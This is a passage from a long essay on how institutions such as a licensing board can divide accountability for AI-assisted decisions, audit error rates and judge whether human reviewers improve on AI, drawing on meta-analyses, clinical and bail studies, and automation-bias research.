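The board can prevent this by writing down, before it uses the AI, who answers for what. "The board is responsible" is too vague, because a tribunal needs a particular person to question. The division below is one possibility.

| Duty | Holder | What the holder must be able to show |
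|---|---|---|
| Purpose and criteria | Head of licensing | Why the board uses AI, and what it counts as fitness to practise |
| Evidence before use | Chief AI officer | Tests of the software, and of reviewers using it, on the board's own files |
| Staffing and time per case | Director of operations | That reviewers get as long per file as they had in the tests |
| Decision records | Records manager | The software version, its output, the reviewer's own view and her reasons |
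| Monitoring of overrides | Head of quality | How often reviewers depart from the AI, and how often they are right to |
| Appeals | Appeals officer, independent of the head of licensing | That someone with power to reverse the decision examined each appeal promptly |
| Suspension | Chief executive | What would make the board stop using the tool, and how it would work without it |

The duties depend on one another. If the director of operations cuts the time per file from 54 minutes to 10, the chief AI officer's evidence no longer applies, and she has to say so. An override rate also means little on its own. Reviewers who depart from the AI in 2% of cases may have excellent software or may be signing without reading. The head of quality can find out only by having someone check a sample of the recommendations that reviewers followed as well as those they rejected. The power to suspend the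 AI is of no practical use if the board has let most of its reviewers go, because applicants would then wait for months.

The American government has adopted several of these duties. *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), a memorandum from OMB, the White House budget office, requires every agency to appoint a chief AI officer and lets agency heads delegate accountability for accepting risk to suitable officials. Agencies must have a plan for discontinuing "high-impact" AI that performs badly, and must stop using such AI if they can't properly reduce the risk. Hunton's *OMB Issues Revised Policies on AI Use and Procurement by Federal Agencies* reports that agencies must also train the people who oversee this AI, offer remedies or appeals to those affected, and publish any waivers with their reasons. However, a footnote in the memorandum says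 that it creates no rights for the public, so a claimant can't use it in court against an agency that ignores it.

### What 300 clean files prove

Monitoring needs numbers, and a simple audit can supply some. Suppose a larger board's AI rejects 10,000 applicants a year automatically. Auditors draw 300 of these rejections at random, read each file in full, and find no mistakes. If a share *p* of all the rejections is wrong, the chance of drawing 300 sound ones is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. The auditors look for the value of *p* at which a clean sample would have only a 5% chance:

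(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099

They can therefore say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 1%. This estimate uses the rule of three, which puts the upper limit at roughly 3/*n* when a sample of *n* files contains no errors. A single error among the 300 files would raise the limit to about 1.6%.

A limit of 1% still allows up to 100 wrongly rejected people a year, and all of them could belong to one group. Suppose 200 of the 10,000 rejected applicants hold diplomas from one small country. A random sample of 300 will include about six of them, and if the audit finds no errors in those six files, it can conclude only that the group's error rate is below about 39%. If the AI wrongly rejected 30% of the group, or 60 people, and nobody else, the audit would still find no errors about one time in six.

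The group therefore needs its own sample. Sixty clean files would lower its limit to about 5%. Getting it below 1% would take 155 of the 200 files, so the board might as well read every one. The board also has to decide in advance which groups to check, and it may not think of the one the software misjudges.

The calculation assumes that auditors recognise every error they see. If they notice only four in five, the limit is about 1.25%, and they'll probably notice fewer if they know what the AI concluded. The result also covers only rejections, so it doesn't measure how often the AI licensed unfit applicants. A software update makes the result out of date. At three hours per file, the audit takes 900 hours, which was all the time the smaller licensing board had for reading files.

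### Whether audits and assessments have changed practice

Critics say that institutional review soon turns into paperwork. An agency fills in an impact assessment, a consultant signs it, and nothing about the decisions changes. Spatola thinks human oversight can become "procedural theater", and impact assessments can become that just as easily.

New York City has the longest experience with compulsory audits of hiring software. According to *Null Compliance* (2024), the city's Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, was the first in the world to require employers to commission and publish bias audits of commercial products. The audits test only whether a tool favours some groups by race or gender, not whether any particular rejection was right. Gerchick and colleagues (2025) collected every audit they could find up to November 2024. They found 116 audits in 44 reports, with audits for only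 about 2% of Fortune 500 companies. An outsider can't tell whether the rest broke the law, used no such tool or decided that the law didn't apply to them.

The city was no better at telling these apart when it enforced the law. In December 2025 the state comptroller, the state's chief auditor, called the enforcement "ineffective" in a review, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), a vendor's guide, reports that among 32 companies the city had found one case of possible non-compliance and the state's auditors found 17. The comptroller's summary, reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), says the city had trouble finding violations when employers did not disclose that they used AI. A later state audit, covered by City & State (2026), found that the city also relies on its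 own agencies to report which AI tools they use.

Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* found that some employers had stopped using the tools because of the law, even though nobody was enforcing it. That may have protected applicants from a biased program, or it may have returned them to inconsistent recruiters.

American federal agencies had until April 3, 2026 to make their high-impact AI comply with the budget office's rules or stop using it. For its article *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*, FedScoop asked 28 agencies what they had done. The Department of Labor said it had paused or discontinued every use that did not comply. Veterans Affairs filled in the new compliance fields for 90 deployed uses and retired four others or moved them back to development. The State Department listed no appeal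 process for either of its two remaining high-impact uses, and NASA had not finished the independent review of its only one. Homeland Security and Justice were among the departments that had published no update.

The Environmental Protection Agency and the Department of Energy moved some tools out of the high-impact category. This can be reasonable, since one of the tools the Energy Department moved was Copilot for Microsoft 365, an office assistant. But an agency that classifies its own tools can escape the rules by relabelling them, much as New York's employers can escape theirs by stressing the human role in decisions.

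There is evidence that review requirements get some tools withdrawn, but very little that they make the remaining ones more accurate or fair. Supporters of Green's stronger proposal can fairly reply that neither scheme tested it, because neither New York's employers nor the federal agencies had to show an elected body that their oversight worked before they started using the tools. But that also means neither scheme provides evidence that the proposal would work. The experience so far suggests at least that someone outside the institution should decide which tools the rules cover and look for undeclared ones.

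### The individual applicant and the remote official

Even a good audit doesn't help a person whose file it didn't include. A man refused because the AI misread his diploma gains nothing from learning that the error rate is below 1%. Holders of the institutional view should concede this limit, and it is why appeals need a separate duty and a separate officer.

Appeals and the random sample can be more effective together. When the appeals officer finds that the software misread one diploma, the head of quality should search for every refusal involving the same university, including those of people who never appealed. Appeals can't replace the random sample, though, because many wrongly refused people don't appeal.

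Senior officials also seem unlikely to answer for a decision any better than a vendor would. The head of licensing may never have read an application or understood the model, and her apology may be as scripted as a software company's. In that case, moving responsibility up from a powerless reviewer would only give it to an uninformed executive.

The best reply is to make each person answer only for what they control. The executive need not explain why the AI misread a particular diploma, but she can be asked to defend the budget she approved, which allowed ten minutes per file. The same principle protects people with less authority. Morgan and colleagues cite a 2022 report on the National Health Service, which found that some of its digital specialists were on administrative pay grades and that few held senior posts. A hospital that made one of them answer for an AI system she had no authority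 to stop would create another moral crumple zone.

Dividing responsibility among seven people also brings back the problem of many hands, since each can blame another. Thompson's remedy would help by making the person the board appointed to look for defects answer for any failure that falls between two people's duties. That person would need access to every file and the right to go over the chief executive's head.

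## Whether people and AI together decide better than either alone

In the licensing board's invented test on 200 old files, reviewers corrected 12 of the AI's errors but overturned 16 of its correct recommendations, so the board would have made fewer mistakes without them. The same bookkeeping works wherever a person reviews an AI's recommendations. Write *a* for the share of cases the AI gets right, *u* for the share of its right answers that reviewers spoil, and *c* for the share of its wrong answers that they correct. The share of final decisions that are right is

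*J* = *a*(1 − *u*) + (1 − *a*)*c*

and this is larger than *a* only if

(1 − *a*)*c* > *au*.

Suppose the AI is right on 900 of 1,000 applications and reviewers spoil 5% of its right answers. That makes 45 new mistakes, so the reviewers have to correct more than 45 of the AI's 100 errors before they improve on it. The more accurate the AI, the harder this gets:

| AI accuracy | AI errors per 1,000 | Right answers spoiled, at 5% | Share of errors reviewers must correct |
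|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 300 | 35 | more than 12% |
| 80% | 200 | 40 | more than 20% |
| 90% | 100 | 45 | more than 45% |
| 95% | 50 | 47.5 | more than 95% |
| 97% | 30 | 48.5 | impossible |

If the AI is right 97% of the time, reviewers who overturn one in twenty of its correct answers lower overall accuracy, even if they correct all its errors. A board that buys more accurate software therefore needs reviewers who override it more selectively.

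Reviewers working with the AI pass the break-even point when they do better than the AI alone. For synergy, they also have to do better than they would without the AI.

### Seven clinical studies, case by case

Campagner and colleagues prove a general version of the break-even condition. Synergy occurs exactly when people correct more of the AI's wrong answers than they overturn right ones, and the AI leads people to correct more of their own wrong first answers than it leads them to abandon right ones. This is close to a definition, but a hospital can use it to decide what to count.

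They applied it to seven studies in which clinicians made a diagnosis, saw the AI's answer and then made a final decision. Their counts give these results:

| Study | Clinicians alone | AI alone | Final decision | AI errors corrected | Right AI answers spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee scans | 76% | 80% | 77% | 203 | 249 |
| Heart tracings | 59% | 70% | 66% | 72 | 102 |
| Endoscopy, bleeding | 73% | 83% | 78% | 414 | 702 |
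| Endoscopy, inflammation | 78% | 81% | 80% | 339 | 360 |
| Endoscopy, ulcerative colitis | 83% | 80% | 84% | 546 | 360 |
| Spine X-rays | 79% | 78% | 88% | 55 | 25 |
| Endoscopy, bowel lesions | 77% | 73% | 80% | 1,199 | 424 |

Only the last three studies found that clinicians and AI together did better than either alone. The clinicians alone were at least as accurate as the AI in those three studies and less accurate in the other four.

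Campagner and colleagues call this a "dominance trap" and suggest that a strong AI discourages people from correcting it. The counts don't entirely fit that explanation. In the knee study, clinicians corrected two-thirds of the AI's errors but also rejected a fifth of its right answers, nearly always by keeping a wrong first diagnosis. They made this mistake more often than they accepted a wrong answer from the AI.

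The spine and bowel studies used real diagnostic systems, and both found synergy. In the other five, researchers simulated the AI's answers. Seven studies are too few to tell whether using a real or simulated AI affects synergy.

### Two meta-analyses

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 measured comparisons from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Most of the experiments tested AI that classified or predicted rather than generated text. On average, people with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (*g* = −0.23).

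People and AI together did better than either alone when people were more accurate than the AI (*g* = 0.46), but worse than the AI alone when the AI was more accurate (*g* = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with a study that used the same interface and an AI of the same accuracy, 73%, for different tasks. When judging whether hotel reviews were fake, people were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, still below the AI's own score. On photographs of birds, they scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI.

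A likely reason is that people who are good at a task are also better at noticing when the AI is wrong. Institutions have most reason to buy AI for work it does better than their staff, but that is also where a human reviewer is most likely to make decisions less accurate.

The type of task mattered too. When people had to choose from a fixed set of answers, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone (*g* = −0.27). When they had to create something, such as a text or an image, the combination did slightly better (*g* = 0.19), although 34 effect sizes were too few to rule out chance. Deciding whether to grant a licence is a choice from a fixed set, while writing the reasons for a refusal is closer to creating something.

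*AutoAnalysis*, the October 2026 update by Vaccaro and colleagues, covers only generative AI and almost entirely different studies. It draws 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers:

| | 2024 meta-analysis | 2026 update |
|---|---|---|
| Augmentation (compared with people alone) | *g* = 0.64 | *g* = 0.53 |
| Synergy (compared with the stronger of the two) | *g* = −0.23 | *g* = −0.35 |

Suppose reviewers working alone average 80 marks out of 100, and their scores typically vary by 10 marks. An augmentation of 0.53 would mean that working with AI raises their average by about five marks. A synergy of −0.35 would mean that reviewers and AI together score three or four marks below whichever of them does better alone.

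Subtracting one figure from the other would be misleading because they come from different sets of experiments. Only 54 of the roughly 450 experiments tested the AI by itself, giving 171 effect sizes. The researchers who ran that test may have chosen unusual tasks. Using the better of two measured scores as the baseline also raises it slightly, because luck can push either score up. But a few odd results are unlikely to explain the loss. Without the eight experiments that fitted the overall pattern worst, it shrank to −0.20 and was still too large to put down to chance.

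The update also found that people gained more from AI when the AI was stronger than they were, which mostly happened in decision tasks. Dividing the work between people and AI was associated with larger gains on both measures. That is encouraging for supporters of partnership, since only three experiments in the 2024 analysis had assigned separate subtasks in advance. Explanations from the AI were associated with greater augmentation, though they had made no detectable difference in the 2024 analysis. Crowdworkers, whom researchers hire online for small tasks, gained less than other participants.

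However, Vaccaro and colleagues tested each feature separately and did not correct for the number of tests. Experiments that divide the work may also differ from the others in their tasks or participants. These results are a good reason to run experiments, but they only weakly support redesigning a licensing process.

### A meta-analysis run by AI

Language models did nearly all the work of the update. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol read the titles and abstracts of 15,495 records. The system had found most of these by following citations to and from studies it had already included. GPT-6.1 Sol passed 2,403 records to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which looked for the full papers, kept 420 and extracted the figures.

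The researchers checked 30 papers at each stage. They also had a model from a different company, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, recheck a random 30 at each stage for mistakes. Claude agreed with 90% of the screening decisions and 83% of the decisions on full papers, and found no wrong figures in the 30 papers whose data it examined. By the rule of three, up to about 10% of all the papers could still contain wrong figures, even if Claude noticed every error in those 30. Models from different companies may also misread a paper in the same way.

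The update also has more ordinary limits. It includes only peer-reviewed papers in English, so evidence about new models is slow to appear in it. Smaller experiments reported larger benefits over people alone, which can happen when researchers leave disappointing results unpublished, so the estimate of 0.53 may be too high. The pooled measures include speed and creative quality as well as accuracy. The results also varied far more between experiments than chance would explain, so the average is a poor forecast for any particular board.

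The exclusion of simple predictive models matters most for high-stakes evaluation because it leaves out the risk scores that courts use. The search also began partly from reviews of education, programming, creative work and medicine. A board that wants to know whether its reviewers improve on its AI will learn more from its own *c* and *u*.

### Counting the same evidence twice

People's trouble with AI advice may come partly from not knowing how much of it is new to them. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a disease that affects one person in 1,000. A doctor and an AI each detect 70% of cases and wrongly flag 1% of healthy people. If one flags a patient and we don't know the other's view, the patient has a 6.5% chance of having the disease. If both flag the patient, and they make their mistakes independently, the chance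 is 83%.

Now suppose the doctor and the AI rely on the same shadow on the scan, so they always flag the same people. The AI's flag then adds no information, and the chance that a flagged person is ill is still 6.5%. A doctor who takes the agreement as independent confirmation will believe the chance is 83% and may order a risky treatment for someone who is almost certainly healthy. Economists call this mistake correlation neglect.

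Amin and colleagues model a person and an AI as each holding some clues from a shared pool. The overlap is the share of the AI's clues that the person already has. Advice helps her if she gains more from the new clues than she loses by using the advice badly, and both amounts depend on the overlap. An AI that becomes more accurate by getting better at what she already knows may not help her at all.

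Much the same team worked out what this means for yes-or-no decisions such as licensing. Take a reviewer who is right 80% of the time on her own, gives the AI's evidence full weight and ignores the overlap completely. The formulas of Kong and colleagues then give these rules:

| Overlap | Withhold the advice | Give the advice | Let the AI decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | never | AI accuracy below 86% | AI accuracy above 86% |
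| 70% | AI accuracy below 70% | 70% to 83% | above 83% |
| 90% | AI accuracy below 77% | 77% to 81% | above 81% |

When the AI is weak and shares much of its evidence with the reviewer, its advice contains little that is new to her. She counts the shared evidence twice, so she decides better without the advice. A stronger AI adds enough new evidence to make up for the double-counting, so the board should show her the advice. An even stronger AI has most of her evidence as well as its own. She can then add only a few clues, and her double-counting does more harm than those clues do good, so the AI decides better alone. As the overlap in evidence grows, the range of AI strength in which the two decide best together gets narrower.

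A reviewer who weighed everything correctly could always copy the AI's answer or ignore it, so removing her would never improve accuracy. The case for full automation on accuracy grounds therefore depends on people misusing the AI's advice. Training might reduce that misuse, as might software that shows the reviewer which documents a recommendation is based on, so she can see that she has already taken them into account.

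The evidence that double-counting is a common cause of failure is thinner than the theory. Kong and colleagues tested their model on data in which crowdworkers answered multiple-choice questions on mathematics, physics and moral reasoning, first alone and then with a language model:

| AI model | AI alone | People with the AI |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-4o | 88.4% | 85.1% |
| Meta's Llama 3.1 8B | 78.7% | 79.5% |

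Across both groups, people scored 61.2% alone and much higher with AI. But those who used GPT-4o did worse than GPT-4o alone, and those who used Llama did only slightly better than Llama alone, a difference that could have been due to chance.

The participants' main mistake was trusting the AI too little. They gave it about a quarter of the weight they should have. The overlap was small, at roughly 7% of GPT-4o's evidence and 13% of Llama's, and the data ruled out that participants ignored it completely. In a simulation that relied on GPT-4o as much as its record justified, accuracy rose by 2.6 points, almost to the level of GPT-4o alone. The same method lowered accuracy with Llama by 1.4 points, probably because the participants could read Llama's reasoning and spot some of its mistakes, which the simulation could not.

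Double-counting may matter more for professionals, who often study the same scan or file as the AI. The radiologists in the 2023 working paper by Agarwal and his co-authors gave the AI too little weight and overlooked that its evidence overlapped with their own. These mistakes can partly cancel out, because giving the AI little weight also limits the effect of any evidence counted twice. Teaching reviewers to trust the AI more, without teaching them about the overlap, could therefore make their decisions worse.

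### When the reviewer does not know how good the AI is

Weighing advice correctly also takes knowledge that reviewers may lack. Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, consider a perfectly rational person who knows how often she and the AI agree but is unsure how closely the AI's answers track the truth. She wants to use the AI in a way that is sure not to leave her worse off on average, however good or bad it is within the range she thinks possible.

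A decision-maker can always find a way to benefit from an AI if it is at least somewhat informative and its errors tend to run opposite to hers, so that it is too pessimistic when she is too optimistic. If their errors tend to run the same way, she can be sure of a benefit only if the AI is accurate enough and her own judgement is poor enough. The more alike their errors are, the more accurate the AI must be and the poorer her judgement must be. She is then relying on the AI mainly because her own judgement is poor, which is closer to an argument for automating the decision than for working together.

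Byun and Wilder found that people and language models tended to err in the same direction on forecasting and social science questions. Telling the models to focus on what others might have missed reduced the similarity but did not reliably remove it.

A licensing board has an advantage over a forecaster because it can test the AI on old files, as long as it repeats the test after every software update.

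### Judges and risk scores in Wisconsin

Most of these experiments took place outside real institutions. An exception is a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, where a judge decides at a first hearing whether an arrested person can go home on a signed promise or must deposit cash as bail. The county used the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a fixed formula that uses a person's age and criminal history to score the risk that they will miss a court date or commit a new crime. A second formula turns the scores into a recommendation, which the judge saw only in cases the researchers chose at random.

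Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, analysed interim trial data on 1,891 first arrests. They counted a release as wrong if the person was then arrested for a new crime, and cash bail as wrong if the person would not have been arrested for a new crime after being released without it. Judges agreed with the AI's recommendation 5.6 percentage points more often when they saw it, but seeing it made no detectable difference to the share of wrong decisions.

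The formula would not have done better by itself. It was harsher than the judges and would have required cash bail from more people who did not need it. Meta's language model Llama 3, given the same facts about each person, was also too harsh.

Whether the judges decide better than the PSA depends on how bad needless bail is compared with releasing someone who is then arrested again. If needless bail is at least 1.78 times as bad, the data favour the judges. At lower ratios, including equal weight, the data are inconclusive, and they don't clearly favour the PSA even if such a release is considered a hundred times worse than needless bail.

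These results come from one county, with a simple formula and a language model that newer ones have long surpassed. They still help balance the studies in which formulas outperformed experts, because the PSA had the form that Meehl recommended and judges did at least as well without it.

### When nobody learns what would have happened

In the Wisconsin trial, as in almost all high-stakes evaluation, earlier decisions determined which cases had known outcomes. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem. When a judge releases someone without cash bail, the court finds out whether they commit a crime, but when the judge requires cash bail, nobody learns what the person would have done after a simple release. Employers and licensing bodies likewise don't learn how the people they reject would have done.

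A simple accuracy score is misleading when a board checks only the people it licensed. The board can make its record look excellent by refusing everyone who seems at all doubtful, because the score leaves out the people it wrongly refused.

Random assignment gets round much of the problem. Suppose the licensing board shows reviewers the AI's advice on a random half of its 1,000 applications and later finds out how the people it licensed have done:

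| | 500 files without advice | 500 files with advice |
|---|---|---|
| Licensed and fit | 360 | 375 |
| Licensed but unfit | 40 | 35 |
| Refused | 100 | 90 |

Because files were randomly assigned to come with advice, the two halves should contain about the same number of fit applicants. The reviewers with advice licensed 15 more fit applicants, so they must have wrongly refused about 15 fewer. They also licensed five fewer unfit applicants. That is about 20 fewer mistakes in 500 files, allowing for chance variation, even though nobody knows which refusals were wrong or how many there were.

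The method requires that the AI's advice affect the outcome only through the judge's decision, so the judge can't, for example, tell an arrested person that a computer predicts he will offend again. The method also can't give an exact score for an AI that never decides by itself, because when the AI would have released someone and the judge did not, no one knows what would have happened after release. Ben-Michael and colleagues could therefore calculate only a range for how much worse or better the PSA would have been alone. The range is narrow when the judge and the AI usually agree, but in Wisconsin they disagreed in more than a quarter of cases.

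### When there is no agreed right answer

For some judgements, even complete records would not show who was right. No later event proves that a manuscript was novel enough to publish, or that a 40-year-old applicant's theft at 19 should have counted against them.

Researchers often treat the majority view of an expert panel as the right answer. This is reasonable for diagnosing a collapsed lung, although it marks anyone who sees something the panel missed as wrong. For judgements of novelty or character, it measures how closely someone agrees with the majority, so an AI trained on past decisions may score very well simply because it has learned what most reviewers say.

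A board can split the judgement into parts and score those that can be checked, such as whether the applicant's hours add up or whether a cited paper contains the claimed result. It can have two reviewers decide the same file separately, with and without AI, to see whether the advice makes them more consistent. Consistency is useful, but consistent decisions can still be wrong. The board can also check whether its reasons for a refusal hold up when the applicant replies. This tests the part of the decision the board is accountable for, and it can be done without knowing the true answer.

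### A trial that would settle the question

The age of the existing experiments also limits their use to a board. GPT-6 Astra read the studies for the 2026 meta-analysis, but peer review is so slow that the studies themselves almost certainly tested older models. If AI keeps improving faster than people do, augmentation should grow and the break-even point should become harder to reach, unless people keep finding facts that are missing from the record. Testing this would require a trial with current software.

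The Swedish mammography trial is the most impressive real-world test so far, but AI never read a scan alone, so the trial couldn't show whether people and AI together do better than AI alone. The routing experiment by Xu and colleagues did test the AI alone, but its human participants were laypeople.

A licensing board could use 2,000 new applications to test whether people and AI decide better together than either does alone. The AI would decide every application by itself. Different reviewers would decide each application without AI, with its advice, under a deferral rule, and with the work divided between them and the AI. No reviewer would see the same application twice, and each arrangement involving people would get the same total reviewer hours.

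The board would need to audit only the files on which two arrangements disagree. Where they reach the same yes-or-no decision, both are right or both are wrong, so the file doesn't affect the difference in their accuracy. Suppose the AI alone and the reviewers with its advice disagree on 200 of the 2,000 files. Three experienced examiners read those 200 in full, without knowing who decided what, and find that the assisted reviewers were right in 120 and the AI in 80. The assisted reviewers are then two percentage points more accurate than the AI. If that were the true difference, a trial of this size would detect it about four times in five. At three hours each per file, the examiners would need 1,800 hours in total, compared with 18,000 to read every file.

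The board would hold back its letters until the examiners had finished. Whenever the arrangements produced different decisions, the applicant would get the examiners' decision, so taking part in the trial would protect applicants from some mistakes.

Before anyone reviews the first file, the board would have to decide how much worse it is to license an unfit applicant than to refuse a fit one. It would publish *c* and *u* along with the overall scores, and report separately on the files on which the examiners disagreed, because those may have no right answer. The reviewers should be the people who normally do the job, working at their normal pace for several months, because people can be unusually careful for a week. The examiners should also read a random sample of the files on which every arrangement produced the same decision. Mistakes in those files wouldn't affect the comparison, but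 each one could still end somebody's career or allow an unfit applicant to practise.

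## Whether reviewers catch AI errors, and whether accountability helps them

A reviewer improves on the AI only if she corrects more mistakes than she introduces, so she has to recognise which files it got wrong. Psychologists studied this problem in aircraft cockpits long before anyone used language models to assess applicants. They were especially concerned about automation bias, which means relying on a machine's output instead of looking at the other evidence. It causes two kinds of error. A radiologist makes an omission error if she overlooks a tumour because the software did not mark it. A caseworker makes a commission error if he refuses a claim because of its high fraud score, although nothing in the file is wrong.

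### How reviewers go wrong

In *Automation*, a report to NASA, Skitka tested 80 students on a simulated flying task with 100 events. Half had an aid that announced events and told them what to do, but it failed to announce six events and gave wrong instructions for six others. The students knew that the aid was fallible and that their gauges and map were always right. Even so, those with the aid missed an average of 2.4 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.2 for those without it. Those with the aid also followed an average of 3.9 of the six wrong instructions, and nearly a quarter followed all six.

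These students underestimated the aid, judging its instructions to be right about 82% of the time when the true figure was 94%. Telling reviewers that the AI makes mistakes may therefore do little to make them check its output. Students with the aid still responded correctly to more events overall, 89 compared with 84 for those without it, because it helped with the 88 ordinary ones. An institution that looked only at total scores would have missed the overreliance.

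People can also rely too little on algorithms. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) reviews experiments on "algorithm aversion", in which people stopped using an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake, even when they knew it was more accurate than people. Most of those experiments involved forecasting, such as predicting sales or students' grades, while research on automation bias has mostly involved monitoring and diagnosis. A licensing board does some of each, so it could have both problems.

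Anchoring is harder to identify. A reviewer who sees a score of 8 out of 10 before she opens a file may interpret everything in it in light of that score. But it is sensible to move towards a good prediction, so a shift in people's estimates doesn't prove that the score misled them.

Reviewers probably also miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare. At 54 minutes per file, a reviewer reads about nine a day. If the AI is right 97% of the time, she sees a wrong recommendation about once every four working days. Skitka's experiment can't show whether this rarity matters, because it did not vary how often the aid failed.

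De-Arteaga and colleagues cite studies in which time pressure and complicated tasks increased overreliance. Celik and Al-Hashimi expect, though they have not measured it, that generative AI will make this worse because it produces material faster than people can check it, and one short answer may contain an assumption that takes days to investigate. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, traces automation bias to technical design and organisations as well as to users. Only the organisation controls one cause of overreliance, the time allowed per file.

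Evidence that reviewers lose skill when they use AI gets more attention than its strength warrants. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) discusses a study of 19 experienced doctors whose hospitals had introduced AI for colonoscopy. In procedures without AI, the share in which they found a precancerous growth fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. However, the patients before and after differed in ways that affect detection, and the number of growths found per procedure did not clearly fall. A better-established finding is that automation left pilots' manual skills largely intact but weakened their ability to diagnose a failure and decide what to do next. Reviewers need the same ability when the AI is wrong.

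### Radiologists who misused good predictions

*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) reports the latest results of a radiology experiment first released in 2023. The researchers recruited 227 professional radiologists to read chest X-rays of past patients. Each radiologist read some X-rays with no other information, some with the AI's estimated probability of disease, some with the patient's clinical history and some with both. The researchers compared the radiologists' answers with the combined judgement of five chest specialists.

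The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Seeing its predictions moved their estimates about 18% closer to the AI's but did not make them more accurate on average. They also took 4% longer with the predictions. The clinical history, which the AI lacked, reduced their average error by 4%.

Gains and losses cancelled out in the average. Confident predictions that a condition was absent helped, while uncertain predictions did harm. When the AI put the probability between 20% and 60%, radiologists raised their own estimates on average, although correctly combining the AI's prediction with their own assessment would have lowered them.

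For example, suppose a condition affects 10% of patients. A radiologist sees a faint shadow and puts the chance of disease at 50%. The AI analyses the same shadow and puts the chance at 30%. She becomes more worried because 30% is well above 10%, even though the AI rated the shadow as less suspicious than she did. In the model that best fitted the data, radiologists ignored the overlap between the AI's evidence and their own, and gave the AI's evidence only about a quarter of its full weight.

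Lack of effort does not seem to explain the result. The researchers offered some randomly chosen radiologists a chance to win $120 for accuracy, and this did not significantly change the effect of AI. Every participant had also seen 50 examples of the AI's output and passed a test on the instructions.

### Child-welfare staff and the faulty scores

Staff at a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, appear to have handled wrong scores better. Call workers there decide whether to send a social worker to investigate a report of possible abuse or neglect. From August 2016 they also saw a score from 1 to 20 estimating the risk that the child would be removed from home or reported again. If the score for removal risk was 18 or more, they needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate.

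The county later discovered that a fault had fed the model wrong inputs, often zeros in place of a family's real history. De-Arteaga and colleagues recalculated the scores for 11,802 reports and compared them with the ones staff had seen. Most of the errors were small. Among reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, staff investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher, compared with about 30% of the rest. Social workers then opened a case for more than half of the investigated families whose scores had been too low and for 15% of the other investigated families, so the call workers had evidently found real signs of trouble.

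Staff were worse at spotting scores that were too high. They investigated 66% of all reports that carried the near-mandatory label, and 57% of those that carried it only because of the fault. Overestimated scores below the top range showed no clear pattern.

"Wrong" means different from the recalculated score, which may itself misjudge a child's risk. Staff who ignored the score and just read the file would have produced much the same pattern. They did not ignore the tool completely, because the share of reports deserving the near-mandatory label that they investigated rose from 58% to 71% after the county introduced the tool. But they were about as likely to investigate those reports when the fault had made the displayed score far too low, so the displayed score can't account for the whole rise.

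### Why the two studies differ

The findings differ partly because the researchers measured different things. De-Arteaga and colleagues tested whether hotline staff departed from the score more often when it was wrong, whereas Agarwal and colleagues tested whether AI made radiologists more accurate. The hotline staff could have caught many wrong scores and still made more mistakes than the tool would have made alone, but De-Arteaga and colleagues did not make that comparison.

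The errors also differed in how easily reviewers could check them. A call worker could open the county's records and find three earlier investigations that the score had missed, but a radiologist who sees a probability of 30% has no record to check it against. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that staff benefited from access to the original data, time to read it, and experience of deciding without a score. They could not vary any of these conditions, so their explanation remains a conjecture.

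Experience and extra information are not enough for reviewers to catch AI errors. The radiologists had trained to read X-rays themselves, and those who received the clinical history gained no more from the AI than those who did not. The most likely explanation is that a faulty input creates a contradiction that a reviewer can find, while an ambiguous image does not. A board should therefore expect its reviewers to catch a misread date more easily than a poor judgement of an applicant's character.

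### Whether answerable people take more care

*Accounting for the Effects of Accountability*, a review by Lerner and Tetlock (1999), concluded that the effects of accountability depend on the circumstances, although supporters of human review often assume that people who must answer for a decision will check it more carefully. Philip Tetlock's experiments in the 1980s had found, in Wilkins's summary of the early research, that accountability reduced some biases and encouraged more complex thinking. According to the review, people think most self-critically when they know, before they form a view, that they will answer to a well-informed audience that has a legitimate reason to ask, cares about accuracy and is more interested in how they decided than in the result. It also helps if they don't know what the audience thinks.

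This last condition distinguishes process accountability from outcome accountability. A licensing board using process accountability asks a reviewer which documents she read and why she accepted the AI's account of a diploma, while a board using outcome accountability judges her by how often her decisions turn out to be right.

Accountability for outcomes sometimes works better than accountability for process. In a ten-month forecasting tournament with more than a thousand people, participants who were accountable for their accuracy did better than those accountable for their methods, and the gap grew over time, though the methods group was better at sharing knowledge. A licensing board has to rely more on process because, unlike forecasters, it can't learn how the applicants it refuses would have performed. The risk is that reviewers write longer notes without thinking any harder.

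Two experiments with students suggest that accountability can reduce overreliance on automation. *Accountability and Automation Bias* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 2000) found that participants made fewer omission and commission errors when they had to answer for their overall performance or their accuracy. In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, 52 students identified targets in simulated combat with an aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. Students with the less accurate aid made more mistakes, but this difference disappeared among those who were held accountable.

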